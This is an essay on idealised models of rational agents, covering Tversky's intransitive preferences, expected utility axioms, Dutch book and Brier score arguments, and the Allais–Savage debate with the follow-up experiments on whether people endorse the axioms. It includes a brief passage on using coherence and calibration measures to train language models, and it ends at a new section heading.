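# Idealised models of rational agents as standards for people and AI systems

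## What an ideal rational agent is, and two ways to read the model

An ideal rational agent is an imaginary decision-maker whose preferences never contradict one another and whose degrees of belief follow the laws of probability. Economists use the idea to predict what buyers and investors will do, philosophers use it to work out what rationality requires, and AI researchers use it to design and test systems that make decisions. No real agent fits this description, so when someone's choices depart from the model, we can ask whether the model describes the person inaccurately or the person chose badly.

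The psychologist Amos Tversky gave a clear example in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered Harvard undergraduates pairs of gambles printed on cards. Each card showed a prize and a disc whose black part represented the chance of winning. Three of the gambles were a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, a 9 in 24 chance of $4.50, and an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. One student faced each pair twenty times over five weeks. The student chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 gamble 70% of the time, and the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 gamble 60% of the time. Given those preferences, the student should also have preferred the $5.00 gamble to the $4.00 gamble, but chose the $4.00 gamble 85% of the time when offered those two.

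Another student explained how this happens. The student chose the bigger prize when the chances of winning looked about the same, and the better chance when they looked clearly different. The small differences ignored at each step added up to a large one across the whole range. When Tversky explained transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C), the students were "almost certain" that their own preferences were transitive.

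Tversky had picked these eight students out of eighteen because they showed signs of the pattern in a trial session, so the experiment shows that such cycles can happen but gives little evidence of how common they are. Researchers also dispute whether they are cycles at all. A person whose tastes change can rank the options consistently on every trial and still appear to have cyclic preferences when the trials are added up. Suppose someone ranks three gambles in the order X, Y, Z on a third of the days, Y, Z, X on another third, and Z, X, Y on the rest. Then they prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X on two thirds of the days each.

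Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a stricter test that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober proposed to deal with this. If a person's preferences are always orderly but drift over time, the rate of choosing X over Y, plus the rate of Y over Z, minus the rate of X over Z, cannot exceed 1. For Tversky's student the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, but with only twenty choices per pair, an excess of that size could easily be due to chance. Ranyard and colleagues kept Tversky's original majority measure, reviewed the replications of the experiment, and found many individuals whose choices went in circles as Tversky's account predicts. The remaining dispute is about what this pattern proves.

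Suppose the cycle is real. Should the student change, or should the model?

### False on purpose

Physicists routinely use false models. In a textbook problem, a block sliding down a frictionless 30-degree slope accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared, whereas a real block with a friction coefficient of 0.2 accelerates at about 3.2. Physicists don't regard this difference as a refutation of mechanics, because they already knew the model left out friction.

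Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as intentionally introducing distortion into a theory. Mäki's *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions* (2020) adds that an idealisation usually involves some kind of perfection, often by setting a value to zero or infinity, such as no friction, no transaction costs or infinitely many traders. Scientists know an idealisation is false when they introduce it, unlike a mistake, which they remove once they discover it is false.

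Modellers sometimes adopt an idealisation intending to remove it later. Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas on the assumption that temperature stays constant (P₁V₁ = P₂V₂). Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, uses it to show how a model can be made more general. Letting temperature vary gives the combined gas law, P₁V₁/T₁ = P₂V₂/T₂. Mäki calls this kind of assumption an "early-step" idealisation.

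Scientists keep other idealisations because they isolate a single mechanism. Mäki compares them to the controls in a laboratory experiment, which hold disturbances constant so that the effect of one mechanism is clear. The frictionless plane isolates the effect of gravity. Its formula for the acceleration, g sin θ, is still a term in the fuller formula, g sin θ − μg cos θ, where θ is the slope and μ the friction coefficient. One physicist can therefore leave out friction as a temporary convenience and another can leave it out to isolate gravity, using the same equation.

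Whether an inaccuracy in a model is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Winsberg and Harvard compare models to subway maps in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*. Passengers do not mind if the map straightens a curved line, but showing two separate stations as a single dot would lead them to plan transfers they cannot make.

The same is true of the ideal agent, who has unlimited time to think and never forgets anything. An economist might plan to relax those assumptions later, or keep them to isolate the effect of prices on demand. But the ideal agent can also serve as a standard, which the frictionless plane cannot, because people think they ought to reason better. The chapter *Rationality, preferences and utility theory* makes this point about economics, where many generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how they ought to choose, unlike chemists' generalisations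 about molecules.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard model of the ideal agent in 1944. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The notation A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them. The expression pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms.

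| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |
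| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p above 0 and up to 1 |

Each of these axioms has critics. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The encyclopedia's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern as finding it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation of reality. Continuity implies that you would accept some small enough risk of death for a gain of $10. Many people deny that they would, but still cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. The choices collected by the French economist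 Maurice Allais violate independence.

What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is a representation theorem. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is some way of assigning a number u, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of lottery L, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities.

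Utilities are derived from preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with three holidays. If you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, you can assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. Bangkok's utility then depends on which lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam you would consider exactly as good as a trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The preferences don't determine the zero point or the size of the unit, so you could instead assign 5 to Cardiff and 1 to Amsterdam. Bangkok would then get 4, which is the same information on a different scale, like a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

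The spacing between the outcomes' values does matter, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks that rain is 60% likely. If walking dry without an umbrella is worth 10, carrying one is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0, then taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain and leaving it gives an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but the walker should leave the umbrella, because leaving it gives an expected 4.4 and taking it gives 4.

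An agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating expected utilities, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of the agent's preferences, not how the agent arrived at them. An agent that calculated expected utilities and one that looked up every answer in an enormous table would have the same utility function if they ranked the options the same way.

Even the claim that the agent has probabilities and utilities needs a further argument, because other descriptions fit the same choices. An agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility can also be described as having a degree of belief in each outcome equal to the square of its probability, and as taking the square root of each belief before weighting the utilities. On this description, the agent gives heads and tails on a fair coin a belief of 0.25 each, which breaks the laws of probability. It also no longer maximises average utility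 weighted by its beliefs, yet it makes all the same choices. Lyle Zynda and other philosophers have pressed this objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main replies. One reply is to stipulate that having a utility function just means having preferences of the right shape. This answers the objection but gives up any claim about what goes on inside the agent. Economists who speak of people choosing "as if" they maximised utility have often been content to make no such claim.

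### Sure losses

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In most of life the agent has to supply them, and the ideal agent's degrees of belief are coherent, meaning that they fit some probability distribution. That takes three conditions. No belief is below 0, a certain truth gets 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the belief that one or the other holds equals the sum of the beliefs in each. One consequence is that beliefs in rain and in no rain must add up to 1. (People also call preferences coherent when they fit some utility function.)

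The best-known argument that beliefs should obey these rules is a betting argument that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose an agent's belief in rain tomorrow is 0.60 and its belief in no rain is 0.50. It is therefore willing to pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 unit if it rains and 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 unit if it does not, and a bookmaker sells it both bets.

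| | Bet on rain | Bet on no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| It stays dry | −0.60 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

The agent has paid 1.10 for a pair of tickets that will return exactly 1 whatever the weather, a certain loss of 0.10. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If the two beliefs had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the agent instead of selling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that a Dutch book exists against any beliefs that break the rules. It also gives the converse, that no Dutch book exists against beliefs that obey the rules, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955.

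The argument is better read as using bets to show that the agent values the same thing inconsistently, which is closer to what Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind. A pair of tickets that is certain to return 1 is worth 1, but the agent has priced it at 1.10. The argument is weak as a prediction that the agent will lose money. The agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may decline to bet, and it would be certain to win if someone bought the same two tickets from it at those prices.

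The matching argument for preferences is the money pump. Suppose Tversky's student starts with the $4.00 gamble and can swap gambles for 5 cents a trade. The student prefers the $4.50 gamble to the $4.00 one, the $5.00 gamble to the $4.50 one, and the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 one. The student therefore pays for three trades and ends up with the original gamble and 15 cents less. A dozen rounds of this would cost $1.80, nearly the gamble's average payoff of $1.83.

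This again assumes that the student cares enough about each swap to pay the fee, and takes the trades one at a time without looking ahead. A student who foresaw the result of the third trade might well refuse the second. Tversky's students did not face this risk, because they played only one of their chosen gambles for money, at the end of each session.

### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can be coherent but very inaccurate. Suppose one announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning, in a place where it rains one day in ten. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against the forecaster. But anyone who knows the climate could profit over time by betting against rain.

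To measure what is wrong here, we need a score that compares the forecasts with the weather. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Our forecaster scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each dry day and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each wet one, an average of 0.73 over ten typical days. Someone who said 50% every day would average 0.25.

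Now consider a forecaster who gives rain a 15% chance and no rain an 80% chance. These probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 95%, and a bookmaker could exploit them. Yet the rain forecasts average a Brier score of about 0.09 and the no-rain forecasts 0.10, which makes this forecaster by far the better person to ask about the weather.

Coherence is still connected to accuracy, and philosophers have used this connection to build a second defence of the probability axioms. *Should we agree?* (2022) separates pragmatic arguments for those axioms, such as the Dutch book, from epistemic ones, which concern how good the beliefs are as beliefs. The earlier agent, with 0.60 for rain and 0.50 for no rain, gets a total Brier score of 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it does not. Had the agent said 0.55 and 0.45, the totals would have been 0.405 and 0.605, which are better in both cases. An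 incoherent agent could always have been more accurate, whatever happened, by holding some coherent set of beliefs instead. The gain may be tiny, as it is here, and coherent beliefs can still be far from the truth. The four axioms for preferences also don't specify what an agent should want, so an agent with appalling goals can satisfy them all.

### Describing, judging and advising

On the descriptive reading, the ideal agent is a theory of what people do, so Tversky's student counts against it. The mathematician Kenneth May read the model this way fifteen years before Tversky published his experiment. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued from the experimental evidence then available that utility theory "cannot reflect, even to an approximation," people's preferences in many economic situations. A defender can answer that the departures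 are small, or that they cancel out in a large market, and researchers can test both claims.

On the normative reading, the ideal agent is a standard, so the mismatch counts against the student. People's failure to meet the standard does not refute it, just as mistakes in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. How people respond when someone points out the conflict seems more relevant. Kenneth MacCrimmon tried this with experienced business executives in 1968, giving them considerations for and against the principles that their choices had broken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the executives later corrected their violations of transitivity but were much less willing to change choices like those in the Allais paradox. Tversky's students also seem to have accepted transitivity as a standard, since they were so sure that they met it.

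Someone who reads the model normatively can wrongly blame people for something the model left out. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a machine with a dial from 0 to 1,000 that can only be turned up. Each step adds an imperceptible amount of pain and earns him $10,000. It seems reasonable for him to prefer each setting to the one before it, and also to prefer 0 to the agony at 1,000. His preferences then form a circle, but it is not obvious that he has made a mistake.

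There is also a case for the student's rule. Tversky describes an employer who treats two applicants as equally bright unless their IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one. The employer's rule is sensible because IQ tests are imprecise, but it can produce a cycle of preferences.

The prescriptive reading asks what advice a limited agent could actually follow. "Have transitive preferences" is not much use to someone in the middle of choosing. They could instead follow the rule "multiply the prize by the chance and take the larger number", provided that the card prints the chance as a number, which Tversky's cards did not. The rule values the three gambles at $1.46, $1.69 and $1.83, and nobody who follows it will have circular preferences.

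Weirich approaches the same problem through theory, removing idealisations from the normative model one at a time. A fully informed agent with unlimited powers of thought should maximise utility. Without full information, the agent should maximise expected utility. If thinking also takes effort, an agent who fails to find the best option may have a good excuse, such as that the decision did not justify the effort of finding it. Weirich's limited agent also saves effort by comparing only the consequences that differ between the options. On this approach, a person can fall short of the ideal agent without being irrational.

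AI developers can use a standard to train and test models, as well as to give advice. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using a large set of adjustable numbers. A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers by changing those numbers, such as the error in the model's predictions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare finished models. The same measure can serve as a benchmark score or a training objective. For example, researchers can report a model's average Brier score on a benchmark, or they can train the model to lower that score. They can also test or train for coherence, for example with a penalty equal to the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the model's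 probabilities for rain and no rain. Under that rule, the agent in the Dutch book would receive a penalty of (1.10 − 1)² = 0.01, and the forecaster who expects rain every day in a dry place would receive none.

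## Savage, Allais and the choices that break expected utility theory

The choices in the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais published in 1953, conflict with independence, the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The executives MacCrimmon studied were reluctant to change similar choices.

Allais asked people to choose between Gambles 1 and 2 below, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin 2019) gives the prizes in millions of French francs. In 1952, 100 million francs was worth roughly $285,000, at the rate of 350 francs to the dollar reported in *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom 2014).

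| | 500 million francs | 100 million francs | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4. In the first choice they can have a fortune for certain, and the chance of a bigger one does not seem worth even a 1% risk of getting nothing. In the second choice they will probably get nothing either way, and an 11% chance feels much like a 10% chance, so they choose the bigger prize.

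Suppose a person who chooses this way has a utility function u, and write u(100) for the utility of 100 million francs. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

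0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100)

This is the reverse of what the first choice implied, so no utility function can produce both choices.

No degree of caution makes choosing Gambles 1 and 4 consistent with expected utility theory, which already allows for caution. We can set u(0) to 0 and u(500) to 1, since the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Choosing Gamble 1 then requires u(100) to be above 10/11, or about 0.909, and choosing Gamble 4 requires it to be below 10/11. A cautious person for whom u(100) is 0.95 should take Gambles 1 and 3, while a bolder person for whom it is 0.85 should take Gambles 2 and 4.

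Suppose a lottery L pays 500 million francs with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Gamble 1 is an 11% chance of 100 million plus an 89% chance of 100 million, and Gamble 2 is an 11% chance of L plus the same 89% chance of 100 million. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as Gambles 1 and 2, except that the 89% part pays nothing. Independence implies that the 89% part should not affect either choice, because it is the same for both gambles in each pair. Both choices should therefore depend only on whether you prefer 100 million francs or L.

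This argument also assumes that people treat an 11% chance of L as the same as a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Someone who doesn't could make Allais's choices without violating independence. Mongin points out that the standard experiments cannot show whether people violate independence or this other assumption. Most theorists have blamed independence, partly because alternative theories that relax it are mathematically easier to develop.

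### Lunch in Paris

Allais and the American statistician Leonard Savage attended a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952. Savage presented an early version of a theory that extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. In his theory, the agent's preferences determine its degrees of belief as well as its utilities. The economist Paul Samuelson also defended expected utility. Its opponents there were essentially three Frenchmen, Allais, Massé and Morlat, who had all trained as economic engineers.

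During a lunch break, Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices. Savage's answers broke one of the axioms of the theory he had come to present (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*). Historians generally think these were the choices Allais later published, although the conference proceedings don't record anyone discussing them. Allais wrote to Savage again two days after the conference closed, and their correspondence continued until the following March. According to Heukelom, Savage even drew a graph of his own utility for money and sent it to Allais.

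Morlat proposed a grimmer example during the conference itself. You first choose between these two gambles:

- a 1% risk of the guillotine, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs
- a 2% risk of the guillotine, a 48% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs

Then you choose between these:

- a 49% risk of the guillotine, a 1% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs
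- a 50% risk of the guillotine and a 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs

In each pair, taking the million francs adds one percentage point to the risk of death. Morlat said that many reasonable people refuse the extra risk in the first pair but accept it in the second, where they already face roughly even odds of dying. These choices violate expected utility theory in the same way as those in Allais's example. None of Morlat's gambles has a certain outcome, so a preference for certainty cannot fully explain the choices, although a 1% risk may feel close to safety.

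### A hundred lottery tickets

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) admits that he chose Gambles 1 and 4 and still feels drawn to them. To think about the problem another way, he then changed the prizes to $500,000 and $2,500,000 and imagined running all four gambles as a lottery in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
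|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the ticket drawn is numbered 12 to 100, the two gambles in each pair pay the same. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 the same as Gamble 2. Both decisions then depend on whether you would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. Savage found that he would rather keep the $500,000, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

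Someone with a greater taste for risk could have followed the same reasoning, kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The table gives a reason to make the two choices match, but which one to change is a matter of personal taste.

Savage called the rule behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle. His example was a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing which. The principle is about events, such as an election result or the number on a ticket, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is about probabilities. The two are not mathematically equivalent, and Mongin finds that both Savage and Allais mixed them up.

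Savage described his change of mind as correcting an error, and compared it to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

Dietrich and colleagues looked for an error in Savage's first answers and found nothing that would ordinarily count as one. Allais had stated every prize and probability, and nothing suggests that Savage misread them, miscalculated or lacked self-control. Their explanation is that the two presentations draw attention to different comparisons. When the gambles appear as lists of probabilities, you compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, which feels like no difference. The table shows ticket 1 separately, so you compare a 1% chance of nothing with no such chance.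 The same effect occurs in the radio example, where $93.85 seems small next to the price of a car and large next to zero.

Savage had a particular reason to trust the table, because his theory starts from states of the world and what each act would bring about in each state, and only later derives probabilities from the agent's preferences. He thought the table showed what the choice was really about. Someone who had not spent years developing that theory might not share his confidence in the table.

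Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had picked a convenient arrangement of tickets. Here is another arrangement of the second pair, with the same probabilities.

| | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $0 | $2,500,000 |

If you leave Gambles 1 and 2 as they were and cross out the tickets on which both gambles in a pair pay the same, the two decisions no longer look identical. Mongin concludes that Savage's reasoning is specious.

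That seems too strong. If you agree that only the probabilities of the prizes matter, and not which tickets carry them, then Gamble 4 is as good in Hagen's arrangement as in Savage's, and you can use whichever you find clearer. If you also agree to ignore tickets on which both gambles pay the same, you have to make matching choices. Hagen's table does show that Savage needed both assumptions, and that the parallel Savage noticed came partly from his layout. People who want to keep Gambles 1 and 4 have to reject one of the assumptions, and Allais rejected the second.

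### Allais's rational man

Textbooks usually present Allais's example as evidence that people don't maximise expected utility. Mongin argues that Allais meant it to attack expected utility as a standard of rationality, and reconstructs the argument from Allais's 1953 article in four steps.

Allais began by saying that everyone already agreed that expected utility theory does not describe real people. He was exaggerating only slightly. At the conference, the economist Jacob Marschak had called the theory "too rigid" as a description. Samuelson had said that it was "rather insignificant" for explaining how real people behave, and that he was defending it as a norm. Only the economist Milton Friedman defended it at length as a generalisation about behaviour.

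The remaining question was whether a rational person would follow the theory. Allais then argued that deriving the theory from axioms cannot settle this, because we can also ask whether a rational person would follow the axioms.

Third, Allais offered a weaker definition of rationality. A rational person ranks all the options in a consistent order, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers one gamble to another that offers at least as good a chance of winning each prize or a better one. Someone can meet all three conditions and still choose Gambles 1 and 4, so expected utility theory demands more than this definition does.

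Defenders of expected utility could reply that Allais had left independence out of his definition. Mongin thinks this is why Allais added a fourth step, which he called the "experimental definition of rationality". It involved observing the choices of people whom others generally regard as rational. If careful people who understand probability choose Gambles 1 and 4, then those choices are compatible with being rational.

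Allais gave two reasons why such people might do so. First, a very prudent person may care about certainty itself, and only Gamble 1 offers it. Second, the chances in a gamble may complement one another, so that the value of an 11% chance of 100 million francs depends on whether the other 89% also pays 100 million or pays nothing. If so, you can't evaluate tickets 1 to 11 on their own, as Savage did.

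Samuelson had already given an argument against this at the conference. Suppose you prefer lottery A to lottery B, and someone offers you a mixture of A with C or a mixture of B with C. If the first draw gives you C, your choice made no difference. Otherwise you get A or B, and you prefer A, so you should choose the mixture with A. Allais replied that choosing before the first draw is a different problem from choosing after it. Before the draw, C might still happen, and that may affect how good A or B looks. Samuelson's argument works if possibilities that don't come about should have no bearing on the value of those that do, but Allais denied that.

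Even if Allais's reasons are good, they show only that a rational person may choose Gambles 1 and 4. Mongin compares caring about certainty to having a particular utility curve for money, which economists regard as neither rational nor irrational. Allais sometimes seemed to want the stronger conclusion that following expected utility could itself be irrational for some people. Mongin suggests that Allais's writing implies an argument for this. If rational people are those who follow general rules they are prepared to answer for, then someone who sincerely holds a rule of putting certainty first would be irrational to choose otherwise. The argument applies only to people who hold such a rule, so it would not make expected utility wrong for everyone.

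Heukelom instead attributes the two sides' failure to find common ground to their different views of axioms. In his account, Savage, like von Neumann and Friedman, thought of axioms as general characterisations. Allais, like Samuelson and the economist William Baumol, thought of them as exact descriptions, so each axiom was an empirical claim that an observation could refute directly. Savage could therefore have tolerated as an exception an example that Allais considered decisive.

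Savage accepted that people often flagrantly depart from expected utility theory, but answered that even a very crude theory of behaviour can be useful. He held it to a much stricter standard as a norm for how people should choose. He wrote that anyone who, after thorough deliberation, keeps a pair of preferences that conflict with the sure-thing principle must abandon or modify the principle. He treated Allais's example as a serious challenge under that rule, so he worked through it in print and reported his own reaction.

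The conference record also supports Mongin's interpretation. Allais told the meeting that the problem was whether a rational man should follow the theory, and that it lay "here and nowhere else". Samuelson, whom Heukelom groups with Allais, defended the theory as a norm at the same meeting. Both accounts could be partly right, since people can disagree both about what axioms are for and about which ones a rational person would accept.

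Mongin also rejects the popular story that theorists defended expected utility as a description until Allais produced his example, then retreated to calling it a norm. Savage did defend it as a description in a 1948 paper with Friedman, but he was already presenting his axioms as principles of conduct by the time of the Paris conference, before anyone had published the example.

Allais's objection had little immediate effect on the theory's popularity. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg paradox and the debate on subjective probabilities*, decision theorists approved of Savage's theory so quickly that he did not have to defend it.

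### Explaining the axiom to people

Allais tested his experimental definition later in 1952 by sending a questionnaire to selected correspondents and giving a shorter version to members of his Paris seminar. He analysed about a hundred responses but did not publish results until 1979, when he reported that 46% had violated expected utility theory on the original pair of choices. His sample of rational people was open to ridicule, since he had relied heavily on professional reputation and the ability to pass exams to choose them. He also didn't test whether the respondents would have stood by their answers after hearing Savage's argument.

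Kenneth MacCrimmon's 1968 experiment tested this with 38 business people. In the version of Allais's problem they faced, according to Mongin, the return on an investment depended on a ball drawn from an urn of 100.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe investment | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| First choice, risky investment | 500% | loss | 5% |
| Second choice, safe investment | 5% | 5% | loss |
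| Second choice, risky investment | 500% | loss | loss |

About 40% of the participants made the Allais choices, taking the safe investment in the first choice and the risky one in the second. The urn has the same structure as Savage's tickets, with the common outcome on the last 89 balls. Setting out the problem in Savage's way therefore did not stop these participants from violating the axiom.

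MacCrimmon then showed the executives two written answers, supposedly from other people. One defended choices that fit the axiom, arguing that you should ignore outcomes the options share. The other defended the Allais choices by appealing to certainty. MacCrimmon asked the executives which answer they accepted and why. The results were mixed, and some people accepted an answer that contradicted their own choices. After two more rounds with small variations, he interviewed each executive, and opinion moved towards the axiom, though they gave way more readily on transitivity.

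The interviews are hard to interpret, because an experimenter trying to check that someone has understood an argument can easily end up persuading them of it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices in their 1974 study, which used Allais's original problem.

Dietrich and colleagues first asked 29 students to choose, and 17 (59%) made the Allais choices. Those 17 then read an argument for the axiom by a fictional Dr S, while the others read an argument for the Allais choices by a fictional Dr A. When everyone chose again, most people in both groups kept their original choices. They note that Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S, but that the sample was too small for the results to be statistically significant.

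In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky showed the same arguments to 39 other people and asked them to rate the arguments before making any choices. The ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but this time the choices clearly followed expected utility. It's difficult to say whether the ratings or the choices reveal what the participants really accepted, and Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion.

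In a 1974 study, Herbert Moskowitz let participants discuss the arguments with one another before choosing again. Their choices moved towards expected utility theory, but a significant proportion of participants stayed with the Allais choices.

MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) asked 19 participants to rate their agreement with a long list of general rules from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Some of the rules were axioms, and others were rules of thumb, such as preferring certainty in some circumstances. On average, participants rated preferring certainty higher than the rules drawn from expected utility theory. Both kinds of rule averaged above 5, however, which suggests that participants tended to agree with whatever they read. Ten of the 19 made choices entirely consistent with expected utility on Allais-type problems, but even they rated preferring certainty higher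 on average than the theory's rules.

In five studies from this period, between 27% and 61% of participants violated expected utility theory on problems like Allais's, with most figures between 27% and 42%. These violations are unlikely to be just random mistakes. People choosing carelessly would sometimes pick Gambles 2 and 3, which also violates the theory, but most violators pick Gambles 1 and 4.

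### Reflective endorsement as a test

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that behaviour is rational for a person if they would not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. This definition would give these experiments a clear purpose. Dietrich and colleagues explain that a decision theorist who accepts it can "preach" the axioms to people, and the theory succeeds as a norm if they then want to change their choices. Savage did want to change his after analysing them himself. If Slovic and Tversky's first result held up in a much larger study, most people who made the Allais choices would stand by them after hearing the case for the axioms, and by Gilboa's definition those choices would be rational for them.

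This test is attractive because it measures people against their own standards. If I buy the radio and then agree that I shouldn't have, nobody has imposed a standard on me. The test also avoids the circularity Allais complained about, since it doesn't use one set of axioms to justify another.

But whether someone endorses an axiom seems to depend a lot on how the experimenter asks. A person may agree in an interview out of politeness, or keep an earlier choice because changing it takes effort. They may also take Gamble 3 when they look at the tickets and go back to Gamble 4 when they look at the probabilities, and someone who keeps switching hasn't endorsed either choice. Savage still felt drawn to Gamble 4 after rejecting it, and settled the matter by deciding that the tickets were the better way to look at the problem. Dietrich and colleagues point out that other people may not approve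 of the same presentation.

Mongin proposes an experiment that would deal with some of this. Participants would make choices, mark the general rules of conduct they endorsed, and then face new problems. The experimenter would count as rational only those whose final choices agreed with those rules. Because the final problems are new, people couldn't pass by repeating their earlier answers. Vincent Eli tried a version of this approach in a 2017 doctoral thesis. Among the participants who counted as rational, more endorsed a rule of preferring certainty than a rule based on expected utility, though Mongin would like the result checked with a wider set of rules.

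Even a perfect version of this experiment would test only whether people follow their own rules, not whether those rules are good. Someone who accepted a sound rule but sometimes broke it would fail, even though someone who consistently followed a foolish rule would pass.

At the Paris conference, Savage described his axioms as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". That claim is false if many people understand the sure-thing principle, see that their choices violate it, and keep those choices across different presentations. The studies from 1968 to 1979 provide some evidence that people do this, but they are small and rarely followed individuals closely enough to show that the same people understood the principle, rejected it and kept violating it.

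Even if most people rejected the sure-thing principle after careful thought, that would not show it is wrong. Savage treated it like a rule of logic, and Dietrich and colleagues think he could legitimately have gone on defending it in that case. But he held himself to a stricter standard and would not defend a principle that conflicted with preferences he still endorsed on reflection. By that standard, Savage could keep the principle because he had given up his preference for Gamble 4. Allais had good reason to reject it, since he thought about the same gambles at least as long and never gave up that preference.

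## Economists' defence of unrealistic models, and what followed when predictions failed

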